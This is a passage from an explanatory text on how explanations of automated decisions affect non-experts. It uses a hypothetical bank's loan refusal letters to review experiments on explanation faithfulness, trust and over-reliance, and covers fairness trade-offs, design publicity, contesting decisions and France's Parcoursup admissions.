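The pattern of mistakes also shows what to rewrite. If many readers think an extra £500 would be enough, the letter should state the income that the bank requires. If they expect approval next year, the letter should say that the bank's rules and their other circumstances may change. The bank then has to test the new version on different people, because the first group will remember the old one.

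## What experiments with non-experts have found

Researchers have studied general questions about explanations, which a bank can't answer by testing its own refusal letter. For example, they have asked whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more faithful, and whether an explanation can persuade people without informing them. Participants usually predict what a system will do or make decisions with its help, so their role is closer to a loan officer's than to a refused applicant's.

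### Whether a more faithful explanation helps

Researchers usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand more. Baer and colleagues tested this on 200 people by controlling exactly how faithful each explanation was.

Participants looked at line graphs and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Each line had 200 points. The researchers had added either a peak, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B, to a randomly placed stretch of 30 points. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so people could not easily see which bump mattered. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the label but did not show the label, so people still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

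The study used no real AI. The researchers chose the labels when they made the graphs, so they knew the true explanation and could make it wrong by a set amount. One group saw the heatmap in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the label. A 70% heatmap was shifted by only about nine points on a 200-point line. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, everyone predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score about 0.50.

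| Correctness of the explanation | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

People with fully correct explanations got nearly 14 of the 20 graphs right, while people with heatmaps at 70% correctness got about 11, one better than guessing. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% did little further harm, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of two answers. They could not tell whether 85% was worse than 100%, because they estimated a loss of just over one answer but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of three to a tiny gain.

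In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 graphs right, while many of the others did no better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. So the worse explanations lowered the average mostly by eliminating high scores, with little effect on people who would have struggled anyway.

Even with a perfect explanation, only 14 of the 51 people named the rule the AI was using. Among the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. In the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who named the rule predicted well. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described only the heatmap, saying for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Similarly, an applicant who gets a bar chart with long bars for "income" and "recent default" could easily learn which facts counted but not how the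 model used them.

These numbers may not apply directly to a bank. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third had a technical background, so a cross-section of loan applicants might well do worse. The graphs were also meaningless by design, whereas most people have some idea of how debt affects a loan application, which might help or mislead them. The experiment tested only heatmaps and one simple rule. It had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the 55% heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

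A bank therefore can't treat 85% as a pass mark, since the same explanation could score completely differently on another test of faithfulness. Real explanation methods may also make messier mistakes than a sideways shift.

Earlier research found weaker links between faithfulness and understanding. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Colin and others in which people studied heatmaps from several real methods, then predicted what an image model would do. People did not clearly predict better with more faithful methods, and for some sets of images they predicted worse. In a study by Nguyen and others, people often classified images correctly despite poor heatmaps, apparently because they could recognise what was in the picture. The methods in such comparisons often differ only slightly in faithfulness, and some produce more cluttered heatmaps than others. Baer's experiment avoids these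 problems, so it is better evidence that faithfulness matters, although it used a much more artificial task.

### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Some researchers have deliberately given people false explanations. In an experiment by Morrison and others, summarised by Baer and colleagues, people identified birds with the help of an AI whose explanations were sometimes incorrect or didn't fit the picture. The wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Cabitza and others saw a similar pattern with logic puzzles. *Imperfections of XAI*, a study with 136 participants, found that imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

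Spitzer and others used text explanations in a task about architectural styles. People who got incorrect explanations did worse both while working with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. This is the most worrying result for someone refused a loan, who will take what they learned from the bank's letter to the next lender.

All of these experiments measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the AI. A false explanation might have lowered their scores just by making them distrust good advice. The tasks also gave people a fair chance of noticing a false explanation, since anyone can see that a bird doesn't have a red beak. Refused applicants have less chance of noticing one, so they would probably be more likely to believe it.

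### Which forms people understand best

Shorter explanations are not always easier to understand. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules about an imaginary alien's meals or medicines, some facts and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. They varied the length of the rules, how many new concepts the rules introduced, and how often terms recurred. New concepts slowed people down a great deal, while repeated terms made much less difference. A bank that introduces the term "debt-to-income ratio" to cut ten words from its letter may therefore make the letter harder to read than if it had used the word "income" three times.

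Simple models are easier to predict, but people don't necessarily make better use of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how it calculated the price and others saw only the result, but the model's estimates were the same for every group.

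People who could see the workings of a model that used only two facts were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when this would have helped them. People who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers thought the extra information had probably distracted them.

This result counts against one of Rudin's arguments for readable models, that people can correct a model sensibly if they know what it takes into account. Loan officers may still be able to do this, since they have training and see hundreds of cases. But a bank shouldn't assume that its officers will catch mistakes just because they can see the formula. It could draw their attention to applicants who are unlike most of the people in the model's data.

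In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some could change an applicant's details and see how the result changed. Others could see the algorithm's inner workings. Both features improved understanding, and interaction helped more, though it took people longer. People's trust in the algorithm's decisions didn't depend on either feature or on how well they understood the algorithm.

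Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems that explained their outputs. Hoffman sorted the explanations into seven types, ranging from a display of basic features to an exchange in which the user and the system adapt to each other. Such exchanges did the most to help people make sense of a system, but they were the least used type.

A newer idea is to let people rewrite the explanation. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) showed 43 people a model's reasoning as a tree of rules. Some could only read the rules, some could edit them, and some could edit them with suggestions from the software. Both groups that could edit understood better than the group that could only read, and the suggestions saved time. The researchers had expected editing to help because people tend to remember better what they have produced themselves.

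However, editing the rules also changed the model. People should find a model easier to predict when they have written part of it, so some of the improvement may have come from the model moving closer to their own ideas. Those ideas weren't always good. In a preliminary study of 14 students, Chen and colleagues found that most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when other rules were more accurate. The students also struggled to choose exact cut-offs, such as which age to use when predicting who has a well-paid job.

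A bank could let refused applicants change the facts in their own application and see the result, although no bank will let them rewrite its lending policy. Changing the facts in an application is the kind of interaction that worked in the admissions experiment. Our loan model would need only two switches for this, one for the default and one for low income. An applicant who flipped each in turn would discover for themselves the explanation given in letter C.

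It is much less clear whether feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases help people most. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes contrasting results. In a study about predicting reoffending, attributions met more of the researchers' criteria than the alternatives when participants knew something about the subject. In a study about predicting incomes, examples of similar people made participants more accurate when the AI was right, while attributions seemed to make participants more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though this was only a trend.

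### Feeling informed without being informed

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. For small favours, people agreed almost as often when given an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as when given a real one. When the person had a lot of copying to do, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

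Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a prototype that recommended meals in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. One group got no explanations, one got real explanations, and one got "placebic" explanations, which sounded like reasons but contained no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

With around ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations. A meal is also a small matter, and Langer's result suggests that people examine the reason more closely when more is at stake. A refused applicant might well notice that "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" explains nothing. But they would find it harder to notice this in a more polished version, such as "Our system compares many aspects of your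 financial profile with those of similar customers".

People are also poor judges of what they have understood. In Baer's experiment, 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although hardly anyone in those groups predicted better than chance. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, those who rated their understanding higher tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, the ratings were almost unrelated to how well people predicted. So if a bank asks customers whether they understood a letter, their answers will be least useful when the letter explains the decision badly.

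There is some evidence that novices are not cautious about explanations they can't check. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to a program for building machine-learning models without coding, and tried it on ten novices and ten experts. The novices rated the explanations more highly than the experts did, and the experts complained more often that the explanations were incomplete and lacked detail.

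The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that people need to know what an explanation should contain to notice that something is missing. Because everyone in the study received explanations, it can't support Abarca and colleagues' further conclusion that explanations made people more confident and made the system seem more predictable.

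People may also take an explanation they can follow as a sign that the decision was fair, though there is little evidence for this. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, built a game in which people reviewed loan applications with advice from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and one about 65%. Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when people could ask questions. Sunny remarks that users often equated "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones, and that they were more accepting of even the less accurate system if they could follow its reasoning.

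Only 15 people took part, and each saw one of the four versions, so each version had fewer than four participants on average. The study also doesn't report any measurement of fairness. The remark is plausible and worth testing properly, and it would be serious if true. Our discriminatory loan model, which used an applicant's neighbourhood, is just as easy to understand as the original.

### Following advice that is wrong

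Trust matters mainly because it affects whether people follow a system's advice. A loan officer who trusts a system may follow its bad advice as well as its good advice, and explanations can make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people rely too much on an AI when it supports its answer with an explanation in ordinary language. Chatbots are good at writing long, plausible explanations, and people tend to believe such text without checking closely whether it is accurate or even consistent.

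Persuading people to defer to a system can help or harm their decisions, depending on how often the system is right when they disagree with it. Suppose a loan officer and a system disagree about 100 applicants, and exactly one of them is right each time. An explanation persuades the officer to defer in 20 more of these cases, whether or not the system is right. If the system is right in 80 of the 100, the officer gains 16 correct decisions and loses four, so the explanation seems to have helped. If the system is right in only 40, the officer gains eight and loses 12, so the same explanation makes the decisions worse overall.

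In both cases, the officer learned nothing about when to trust the system. To show that an explanation is informative, an experiment has to include many cases where the AI is wrong and find that people defer to the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Baer and colleagues mention several studies in which explanations did reduce people's reliance on bad advice and improve their decisions.

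Researchers often measure people's trust in an AI system but not their reliance on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance, meaning how willing people were to hand the task over to the system. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations will lead its doctors to follow wrong advice would learn little from how confident the doctors felt.

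### Trust in court rulings and the decision to appeal

Most of the experiments so far concern people who use a system. In a recent one, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026. One group learned how the AI worked in general (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the third got no explanation.

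Both explanations increased trust. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and 4.33 with the outcome explanation. These changes are sizeable, but people still leaned towards appealing on average, since both scores are above the scale's midpoint of 4.

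The type of explanation made little difference. Explaining the actual recommendation reduced the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and explaining how the AI works in general reduced it by 0.80, even though people can't learn from a general account whether the court made a mistake in their own case. The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. Much of the benefit might therefore come from receiving any explanation at all, whatever it contains. A fourth group given an empty explanation would have helped to settle this.

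If the ruling was correct, it is probably good that fewer people want to appeal after an explanation. An appeal takes money and time, and people who understand why they lost may be able to put the case behind them. Treating people with respect also has value in itself, even when they have lost. But if the ruling was wrong, the explanation has discouraged someone from getting it corrected.

The average intention to appeal doesn't show whether an explanation informed people or merely reassured them. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them wrongly, and 60% appeal when given no explanation. A merely reassuring explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal, and the rate falls to 45%. An informative explanation lets people who lost wrongly see the mistake, so 80% of them appeal, compared with 40% of those who lost rightly. The overall rate is then 44%, almost the same as with the reassuring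 explanation.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | 540 | 405 | 360 |
| Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| All appeals | 600 | 450 | 440 |
| Wrong rulings that nobody challenges | 40 | 55 | 20 |

The two explanations reduce appeals by almost the same amount, but one leaves 55 people with an uncorrected injustice and the other leaves 20. An organisation that counts only appeals or complaints would think both worked equally well. It might even prefer the reassuring explanation, which is easier to write and gives people less to dispute.

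Researchers could test for this by planting an error in some of the imagined rulings, such as a payment the court overlooked, and checking whether the explanation makes people *more* likely to appeal those rulings. A bank could do the same with its refusal letter. If readers whose file contains a mistake are no more likely to ask for a review than other readers, the letter is calming people without informing them.

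*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) distinguishes "trust enforcement", which tries to produce trust by giving people selected information, from "trust empowerment", which gives them everything relevant and lets them decide how much to trust. An explanation of a court's ruling is much closer to empowerment if it includes the facts the court relied on and how to challenge them.

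Explanations may also affect whether people accept AI in court. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* in which people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were more interpretable. These experiments again measured perceived fairness, which a court could increase without making its procedure any fairer.

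We also don't know whether real litigants behave like people who imagine losing a case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people in the UK justice system were affected when AI helped triage, advise on or decide their cases. Existing evaluations mostly cover the staff who operate the systems. Someone who has lost their home may read an explanation much more critically than a volunteer, or may be too upset to read it.

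### What the studies add up to, and why they disagree

A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of many studies. This should help when individual studies are small and contradict one another, as experiments with non-experts often do.

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is fairly weak, though they call it moderate. Explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation), and the rest is related to other factors, such as who built the system. In one study they describe, people in Vienna used a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. They appreciated its detailed account of the calculations, but trusted it mainly because it came from researchers rather than a for-profit company.

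Haag (2026) combined 27 articles in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. Most of this improvement came from the advice, because explanations added little when Haag compared people who had both with people who had only the advice, in studies with 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the true gain may be even smaller.

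Studies disagree partly because they compare explained systems with different things. People given an AI system with explanations usually do much better than people with no system, but only slightly better than people given the same system without explanations. Researchers may describe either result as the effect of "explainable AI", so the meaning of a claim that explanations improved people's decisions depends on what the comparison group had.

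The findings also depend on how often the AI in the experiment was right. As the example of the 100 disagreements showed, an explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the AI will improve their decisions with a good system and worsen them with a bad one. Researchers choose how many mistakes their AI makes, so they can partly determine the result without meaning to.

The tasks also differ in how much participants already know. They often don't need an explanation to judge photographs of birds, but they were helpless without one when using Baer's graphs. Explanations may matter most when people know enough to use them but not enough to do the task without help, though none of these studies has shown this directly.

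Researchers may say an explanation "worked" because people liked it, trusted the system, predicted its output or made better decisions, but an explanation often achieves one of these results without another. In the admissions experiment, explanations improved understanding without affecting trust. The meal recommender's explanations produced trust even though they contained nothing to understand. In the apartment experiment, showing people how the model worked made its output easier to predict but its mistakes harder to spot.

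Haag also found that the type of explanation, whether an attribution, a counterfactual or an example, made no significant difference to performance. But all of Haag's studies concern people choosing between set options with an AI's help, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, so the result doesn't show that the bank's three letters are equally useful to a refused applicant. The applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, which letter C explains correctly and letter A misrepresents. To choose a letter, the bank still has to run its own test with its own readers.

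## Justifying the design and the outcome to the people affected

Suppose letter C passes its test, and the applicant understands that the bank refused the loan because of the combination of a recent default and a low income. They might still ask why that combination should be enough to refuse anyone. To answer, the bank has to defend both the refusal and the choices behind it, which its staff made long before this application arrived.

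### Choices that the explanation leaves undefended

The loan model rests on at least four choices that letter C doesn't mention.

| Choice | What the applicant could ask | Evidence that would help defend it |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts who will not repay | Why predict this, and what counts as not repaying? | The exact definition, and a comparison with other targets, such as whether people could afford the repayments |
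| Income counts | Why hold a low income against people? | Tests showing that predictions get worse without it, and that a fairer measure, such as money left after bills, doesn't work as well |
| The cut-off is 0.50 | Why not 0.60, or 0.90? | What a repaid loan earns and an unpaid one costs, for the borrower as well as the bank |
| The bank accepts some wrong refusals | Who bears them? | The share of reliable payers that the bank refuses in each group |

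The cut-off may seem natural because 0.50 is halfway, but that is no reason for it. If the bank cares only about money, it should lend as long as the risk is below this limit:

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Here the gain is what the bank earns when someone repays, and the loss is what it loses when someone doesn't. If both are £1,000, the limit is 0.50. If an unpaid loan costs the bank £4,000, the limit falls to 0.20, and the bank should also refuse people who have only one of the two problems. So 0.50 makes financial sense only if gains and losses are about equal. Even then, the calculation includes only the bank's own gains and losses. Borrowers who can't repay get deeper into debt, and people the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

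Wrong refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the model's risk estimates are equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 700 people have neither a low income nor a recent default, 150 have only a low income, 50 have only a recent default, and 100 have both. In group B, which is poorer, the corresponding numbers are 300, 300, 100 and 300.

| | Group A | Group B |
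|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 780 | 585 |
| People the bank refuses | 100 | 300 |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 15 | 45 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 85% | 85% |
| Share of reliable payers refused | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The bank can truthfully say that its refusals are equally accurate for both groups, but a member of group B can also truthfully object that the bank turns away four times as large a share of their group's reliable payers. Leslie lists both measures among the recognised definitions of fairness and warns that the definitions conflict. A more lenient limit for group B would narrow the gap, but the bank would then treat people with identical files differently.

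### Recording how the bank made its choices

A bank that looks for its reasons only after a complaint will be tempted to make them up. To justify the process, Leslie therefore tells teams to keep a *process log*, which gathers the records of how they built, tested and monitored the system. It should show who was responsible for what at each stage, and when the team must reassess the system. The records include a factsheet on where the data came from, how the team prepared them, and whether it thought them representative, sufficient and up to date. For the cut-off, a useful entry would record who chose 0.50, which alternatives they considered and which figures they relied on.

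The team also carries out a *stakeholder impact assessment* at three points. When it first defines the problem, it identifies who will be affected and who is most vulnerable, and asks whether its target is a "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition" of what it wants to achieve. If the effects could be significant, it invites the public to comment. Before launch, it checks whether the finished model still fits the assessment, and publishes the result. Once the system is running, the team periodically revisits the assessment after another public consultation, and compares the assessment's predictions with what has happened to people.

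The team assesses its own project, which is an obvious weakness. Leslie partly makes up for this by requiring publication and by asking that peers and overseers be able to probe the system. But the guide is for public bodies, and a bank would have to choose to do the same. It would probably learn most by consulting people it had refused. Alfrink (2022) argues that AI systems should be open to human intervention during design and development, as well as after a decision. Someone who objects to the target while the system is being built can change it for everyone, whereas a refused applicant can usually hope to change only their own result.

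### Weighing this refusal

To justify the outcome, the bank assesses its verified explanation against Leslie's three criteria. In this case, it might ask the following questions.

To judge whether refusing a loan is ethically permissible, we can ask whether the loan would have been likely to harm the applicant, and whether the refusal leaves them able to plan and to be heard if they disagree.

*Fairness.* Did the data include enough people on low incomes who repaid? Is income standing in for something the bank should not consider, such as disability? Would anyone else with the same file have got the same decision?

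Questions about safety include how often the model is right about people with both problems, and whether it was built before a rise in prices or unemployment that has changed who can repay.

Leslie gives no formula for combining the answers and advises teams to discuss how to weigh conflicting values, so two careful banks could reach different conclusions about the same refusal. To judge how much explanation is needed, the guide offers a "translation rule" that users must explain and justify a system's results more when more human choices and social values went into it. A program that looks for tumours in scans involves few social categories, so its users mostly have to show that it is safe and serves patients well. A program that predicts which children are at risk may draw on welfare records, mental health and family history, which a social worker has to interpret in light of the family's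 life. A loan model seems closer to the child-risk program, since "low income" and "default" can each describe people in very different circumstances.

If the evidence holds up, the bank could add something like this to letter C:

"We lend to make a profit, and we try not to lend to people who are unlikely to manage the repayments. In our tests on past loans, about 85 in 100 people with a recent default and a low income did not repay. We refuse a loan when we think the chance of repayment is below half, because below that point we lose money on average. We use the same rule for everyone, and it makes mistakes. About 15 in 100 people we refuse for these reasons would have repaid, and you may be one of them. If your default had a cause that is now over, or your income has changed, you can send us the evidence, and someone who can change the decision will look at it."

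The bank must be able to support each claim in the letter. The figure of 85 is the hardest to support, because a bank that refuses everyone with both problems never finds out which of them would have repaid. It needs records from before it adopted the rule, or it has to approve a few such applicants at random and see whether they repay. The letter's last sentence is false unless the bank has given someone the authority to overturn refusals. If the applicant belongs to group B, leaving out the unequal error rates would make the letter misleadingly reassuring, so the bank should at least tell people where to find them.

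Bank staff should write the justification for refusing someone. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications, because facts alone can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. Muralidharan and Savulescu, the latter a co-author of both papers, define "algorithmic justifiability" differently, as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. A bank could use software to insert the right figures, but its staff would still have to decide whether those figures justify a refusal.

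### Publishing goals and test results

Much of this evidence concerns the system as a whole, so the bank could publish it once instead of repeating it in every letter. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that organisations do this for any algorithm that makes or guides decisions about people. They object that a counterfactual explanation assumes the facts it mentions are acceptable grounds for a decision. It can also mislead. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved them if they had been of another race will suspect discrimination, although the bank may have included race to make its errors more equal.

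*Design publicity* has four parts, which Loi and colleagues mostly illustrate with a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists.

- *Value*: the organisation states its goals and the limits it has set on them. The stadium wants to prevent attacks, treat people fairly and avoid disrupting matches.
- *Translation*: it states how it turned those goals into something measurable. The stadium's supplier might count turning away an innocent fan as exactly as bad as letting in a terrorist, and define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders.
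- *Performance*: it publishes test results on those measures, and describes the test data and the conditions in which the system works less well, such as poor light.
- *Consistency*: it shows that it applies the same algorithm to everyone, and announces any changes.

Translating a goal into a measurable target can hide important decisions. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count someone as lost if they bring in no revenue for a year, or only if they also take no flights. The first definition includes people who are still flying on free tickets. A bank might count someone as not repaying if they miss three payments in a row, or only if they never pay the money back.

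Loi and colleagues deliberately make the stadium's claims easy to attack. A security expert could object that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan, and a campaign group could point to racial bias in the database of suspects. Neither needs to understand how the software compares faces. Design publicity can therefore work for a system whose internals nobody can follow, because people set its goals and chose its measures, and anyone with suitable test cases can count its mistakes.

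For the loan model, the bank would publish its reasons for lending, its definition of not repaying, the gains and losses it used to set the cut-off, and the table of errors for groups A and B. It would also announce when it retrained the model. Loi and colleagues think that in high-stakes decisions only a considerable improvement in performance justifies changing the model, because after a change two people with the same file may get different answers a month apart.

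A bank may be unwilling to publish everything, perhaps because it fears that people will use the details to game the system. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, argue that public bodies can be accountable through auditors as well as by publishing information directly. After comparing 16 sets of guidelines, they conclude that the debate needs more clarity about what auditors are entitled to see and what an audit is for. They also point out that answers from frontline staff may not be enough. In their example, a poorly trained personnel officer sincerely defends a ranking of job candidates, unaware that the software is unsuitable for that job. Likewise, a loan officer can't defend a cut-off that somebody else chose, so the bank has to name someone who can.

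### Contesting a decision by appeal to a norm

Publication lets the public argue about the policy, but our applicant also needs a way to contest their own refusal. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer have developed a framework called Algocate for justifying decisions to the people affected. As Tajouri and colleagues describe it, people ask the decision system questions and receive answers suited to them. If they challenge the decision, the organisation has to justify it by reference to a norm from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. The dispute is then about whether the decision meets the norm, not how the software works.

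A bank could adapt this by asking the applicant to name a norm that they think the refusal breaks, such as "Lenders should not count debts that I took on because of an illness and have since repaid". The bank then either accepts the norm or explains which other norm overrides it. If it accepts the norm, it checks whether the refusal breaks it, given the facts of the case, and changes the decision if so.

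This can work with a black box because the comparison uses only the file, the result and the norm. Aler Tubella (2020) proposes combining established software engineering with explicit rules for contesting the decisions of opaque systems. For example, the bank could write the rule "Two applications that differ only in address must get the same result" and test it by running such pairs through the model. If the file didn't record why people had defaulted, the bank couldn't test the norm about illness this way, and a person would have to look at the evidence.

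Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented dialogue that shows how it can go wrong. A lender refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of their income, which it says is the limit under its credit policy and national regulation. The applicant answers that they have just got a better-paid permanent job. The lender replies that it must apply the same standard to everyone. But the applicant is asking the lender to apply that same standard to their current income, and if the result is below 45%, the norm supports their case.

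Tajouri and colleagues don't think a justification has to cite an external norm. But requiring a bank to cite one lets somebody else check whether the decision complies with it.

### What French universities told rejected applicants

France's university admissions system is an example of an organisation explaining and justifying the wrong things. Traditionally, French universities were open to everyone who finished secondary school. In 2009 the state introduced a national platform, APB, on which pupils ranked up to 24 choices. In crowded subjects such as medicine, law and psychology, universities often had to draw lots between equally good candidates. France's highest administrative court said in December 2017 that drawing lots had no legal basis.

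The government replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018. Pupils now list ten choices without ranking them, and the platform uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a well-known method for matching people with places. But each university, and sometimes each department, judges applicants by its own criteria, either by hand or with a local algorithm. A separate platform, Monmaster, handles master's degrees.

Tajouri and colleagues sort what applicants received into four forms of explanation and justification.

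| Form | What applicants were offered | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help with the platform and information about its algorithm | Advice about which courses and universities to list |
| Norm-oriented | Assurance that the system obeys the law | Admission by merit, so that good pupils get the course they choose |
| Expressive | An efficient match between choices and places | Recognition of the applicant as a person |
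| Communicative | Standard replies, with little chance of a conversation | A chance to make their case to the people who run the course |

None of the four succeeded in justifying rejections. The technical information accurately described the matching algorithm, which anyone can study, but applicants cared about how departments had judged them, and often they didn't know. The legal assurance might explain why the designers built the platform as they did, but it didn't answer people who thought the system was legal but unfair. Some parents complained that everyone hid behind the algorithm.

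The communicative form failed because applicants received very little explanation. Regional commissions receive about 23,000 appeals a year, and a single department may get between 500 and 1,000 further requests. Universities may answer these requests with text that their legal and academic staff prepared in advance. On Monmaster, a rejected applicant might learn that their level was "satisfactory" while those admitted were "excellent". According to a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie on challenges to Parcoursup, the rules forbid selecting master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said this happened in practice. The book also describes a student with a very respectable record who had interned with notaries and planned to become one. A master's course in notarial law rejected her, and she felt it had ignored all of this.

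Tajouri and colleagues conclude that only a genuine dialogue could convincingly justify such decisions. This is plausible, but they applied their framework to existing accounts and didn't test different replies on applicants. The people who appeal may also not be typical. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair, and appeals are especially likely to come from pupils with very good records and well-educated parents. Dialogue also takes a lot of time, since spending half an hour on each of 1,000 requests would occupy one person for about three months. It can't create more places either, so some excellent candidates will still miss out.

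A more modest improvement would be to tell each applicant which criteria the department actually used, how the applicant did on each, and why the department thought those criteria suitable. The head of one psychology department admitted that selecting by grades rather than motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". Applicants might not like that reason, but knowing it would let them challenge it.

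### Rhetoric, disagreement and mistakes

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a justification could be an "opiate for the masses", which placates people and suppresses criticism. They reply that even an insincere justification is a check on power, because it commits the organisation to a claim that others can examine. This works only if someone does examine the claim and the organisation can't keep changing its story. In a continuation of their flu example, the hospital responds to the racial imbalance by switching from the sickest patients to the poorest. Even if the final totals look balanced, the hospital owes people an explanation for the switch. If a bank records its reasons for the cut-off before refusing anyone, it can't later tell one applicant that it was protecting its profits and another that it was protecting them from debt, unless it recorded both reasons.

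People also disagree about the norms themselves, as groups A and B might about fairness. Loi and colleagues don't expect design publicity to end such disputes. They require only that an organisation declare its choices openly enough for others to criticise them and for it to revise them. Babic and colleagues reject the idea of settling moral questions by counting opinions, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. The bank therefore can't prove that it has chosen the right definition of fairness. It can say which one it chose, how that choice disadvantages group B, and why it thinks the alternatives are worse, though some refused applicants will reasonably remain unconvinced.

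The hardest refusal to justify is that of an applicant who accepts the whole policy and would have repaid the loan, but Loi and colleagues argue that even this can be justified. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just institution's results are just if it applies its rules consistently. No lender can predict repayment perfectly, because people's choices affect what happens, and because the necessary information may not exist, may cost too much, or may invade people's privacy. If the bank's goals and error rates are acceptable and it applies the same rule to everyone, its unavoidable mistakes are acceptable too.

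The applicant might ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that allocates scarce treatment at random, until a staff member gives it to the head physician's son when he needs it. Making an exception for one person is unfair to the rest, and making one for everyone who wanted it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

This answer is persuasive for mistakes that nobody could have avoided, but a bank could easily use it to excuse avoidable ones too. If the bank has confused an applicant with someone else, it hasn't applied its rule to that applicant, so correcting the file isn't special treatment. Considering evidence that an illness caused the default isn't an exception either, as long as every applicant may submit such evidence. The argument from consistency applies to the 15 in 100 only after the bank has given them a real chance to show that they are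 different. Even then, the bank should tell them that they may be among its mistakes, as the sample letter does, and not that the model has shown they can't be trusted with credit.

### Where a justification needs interpretability

The bank can defend some of its choices just as well without knowing how our loan model works inside. People chose the target and the cut-off, and the error rates for groups A and B come from counting results.

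Suppose the bank defends its use of income by saying that income shows whether people can afford the repayments. That is a good reason for a lender to consider income, but the model may be using it in some other way. If raising an applicant's income from £20,000 to £25,000 sometimes *increases* their risk score, affordability can't fully explain how the model uses income. The bank has to test how the score responds to income before it can honestly offer this defence, and such testing is a matter of interpretability.

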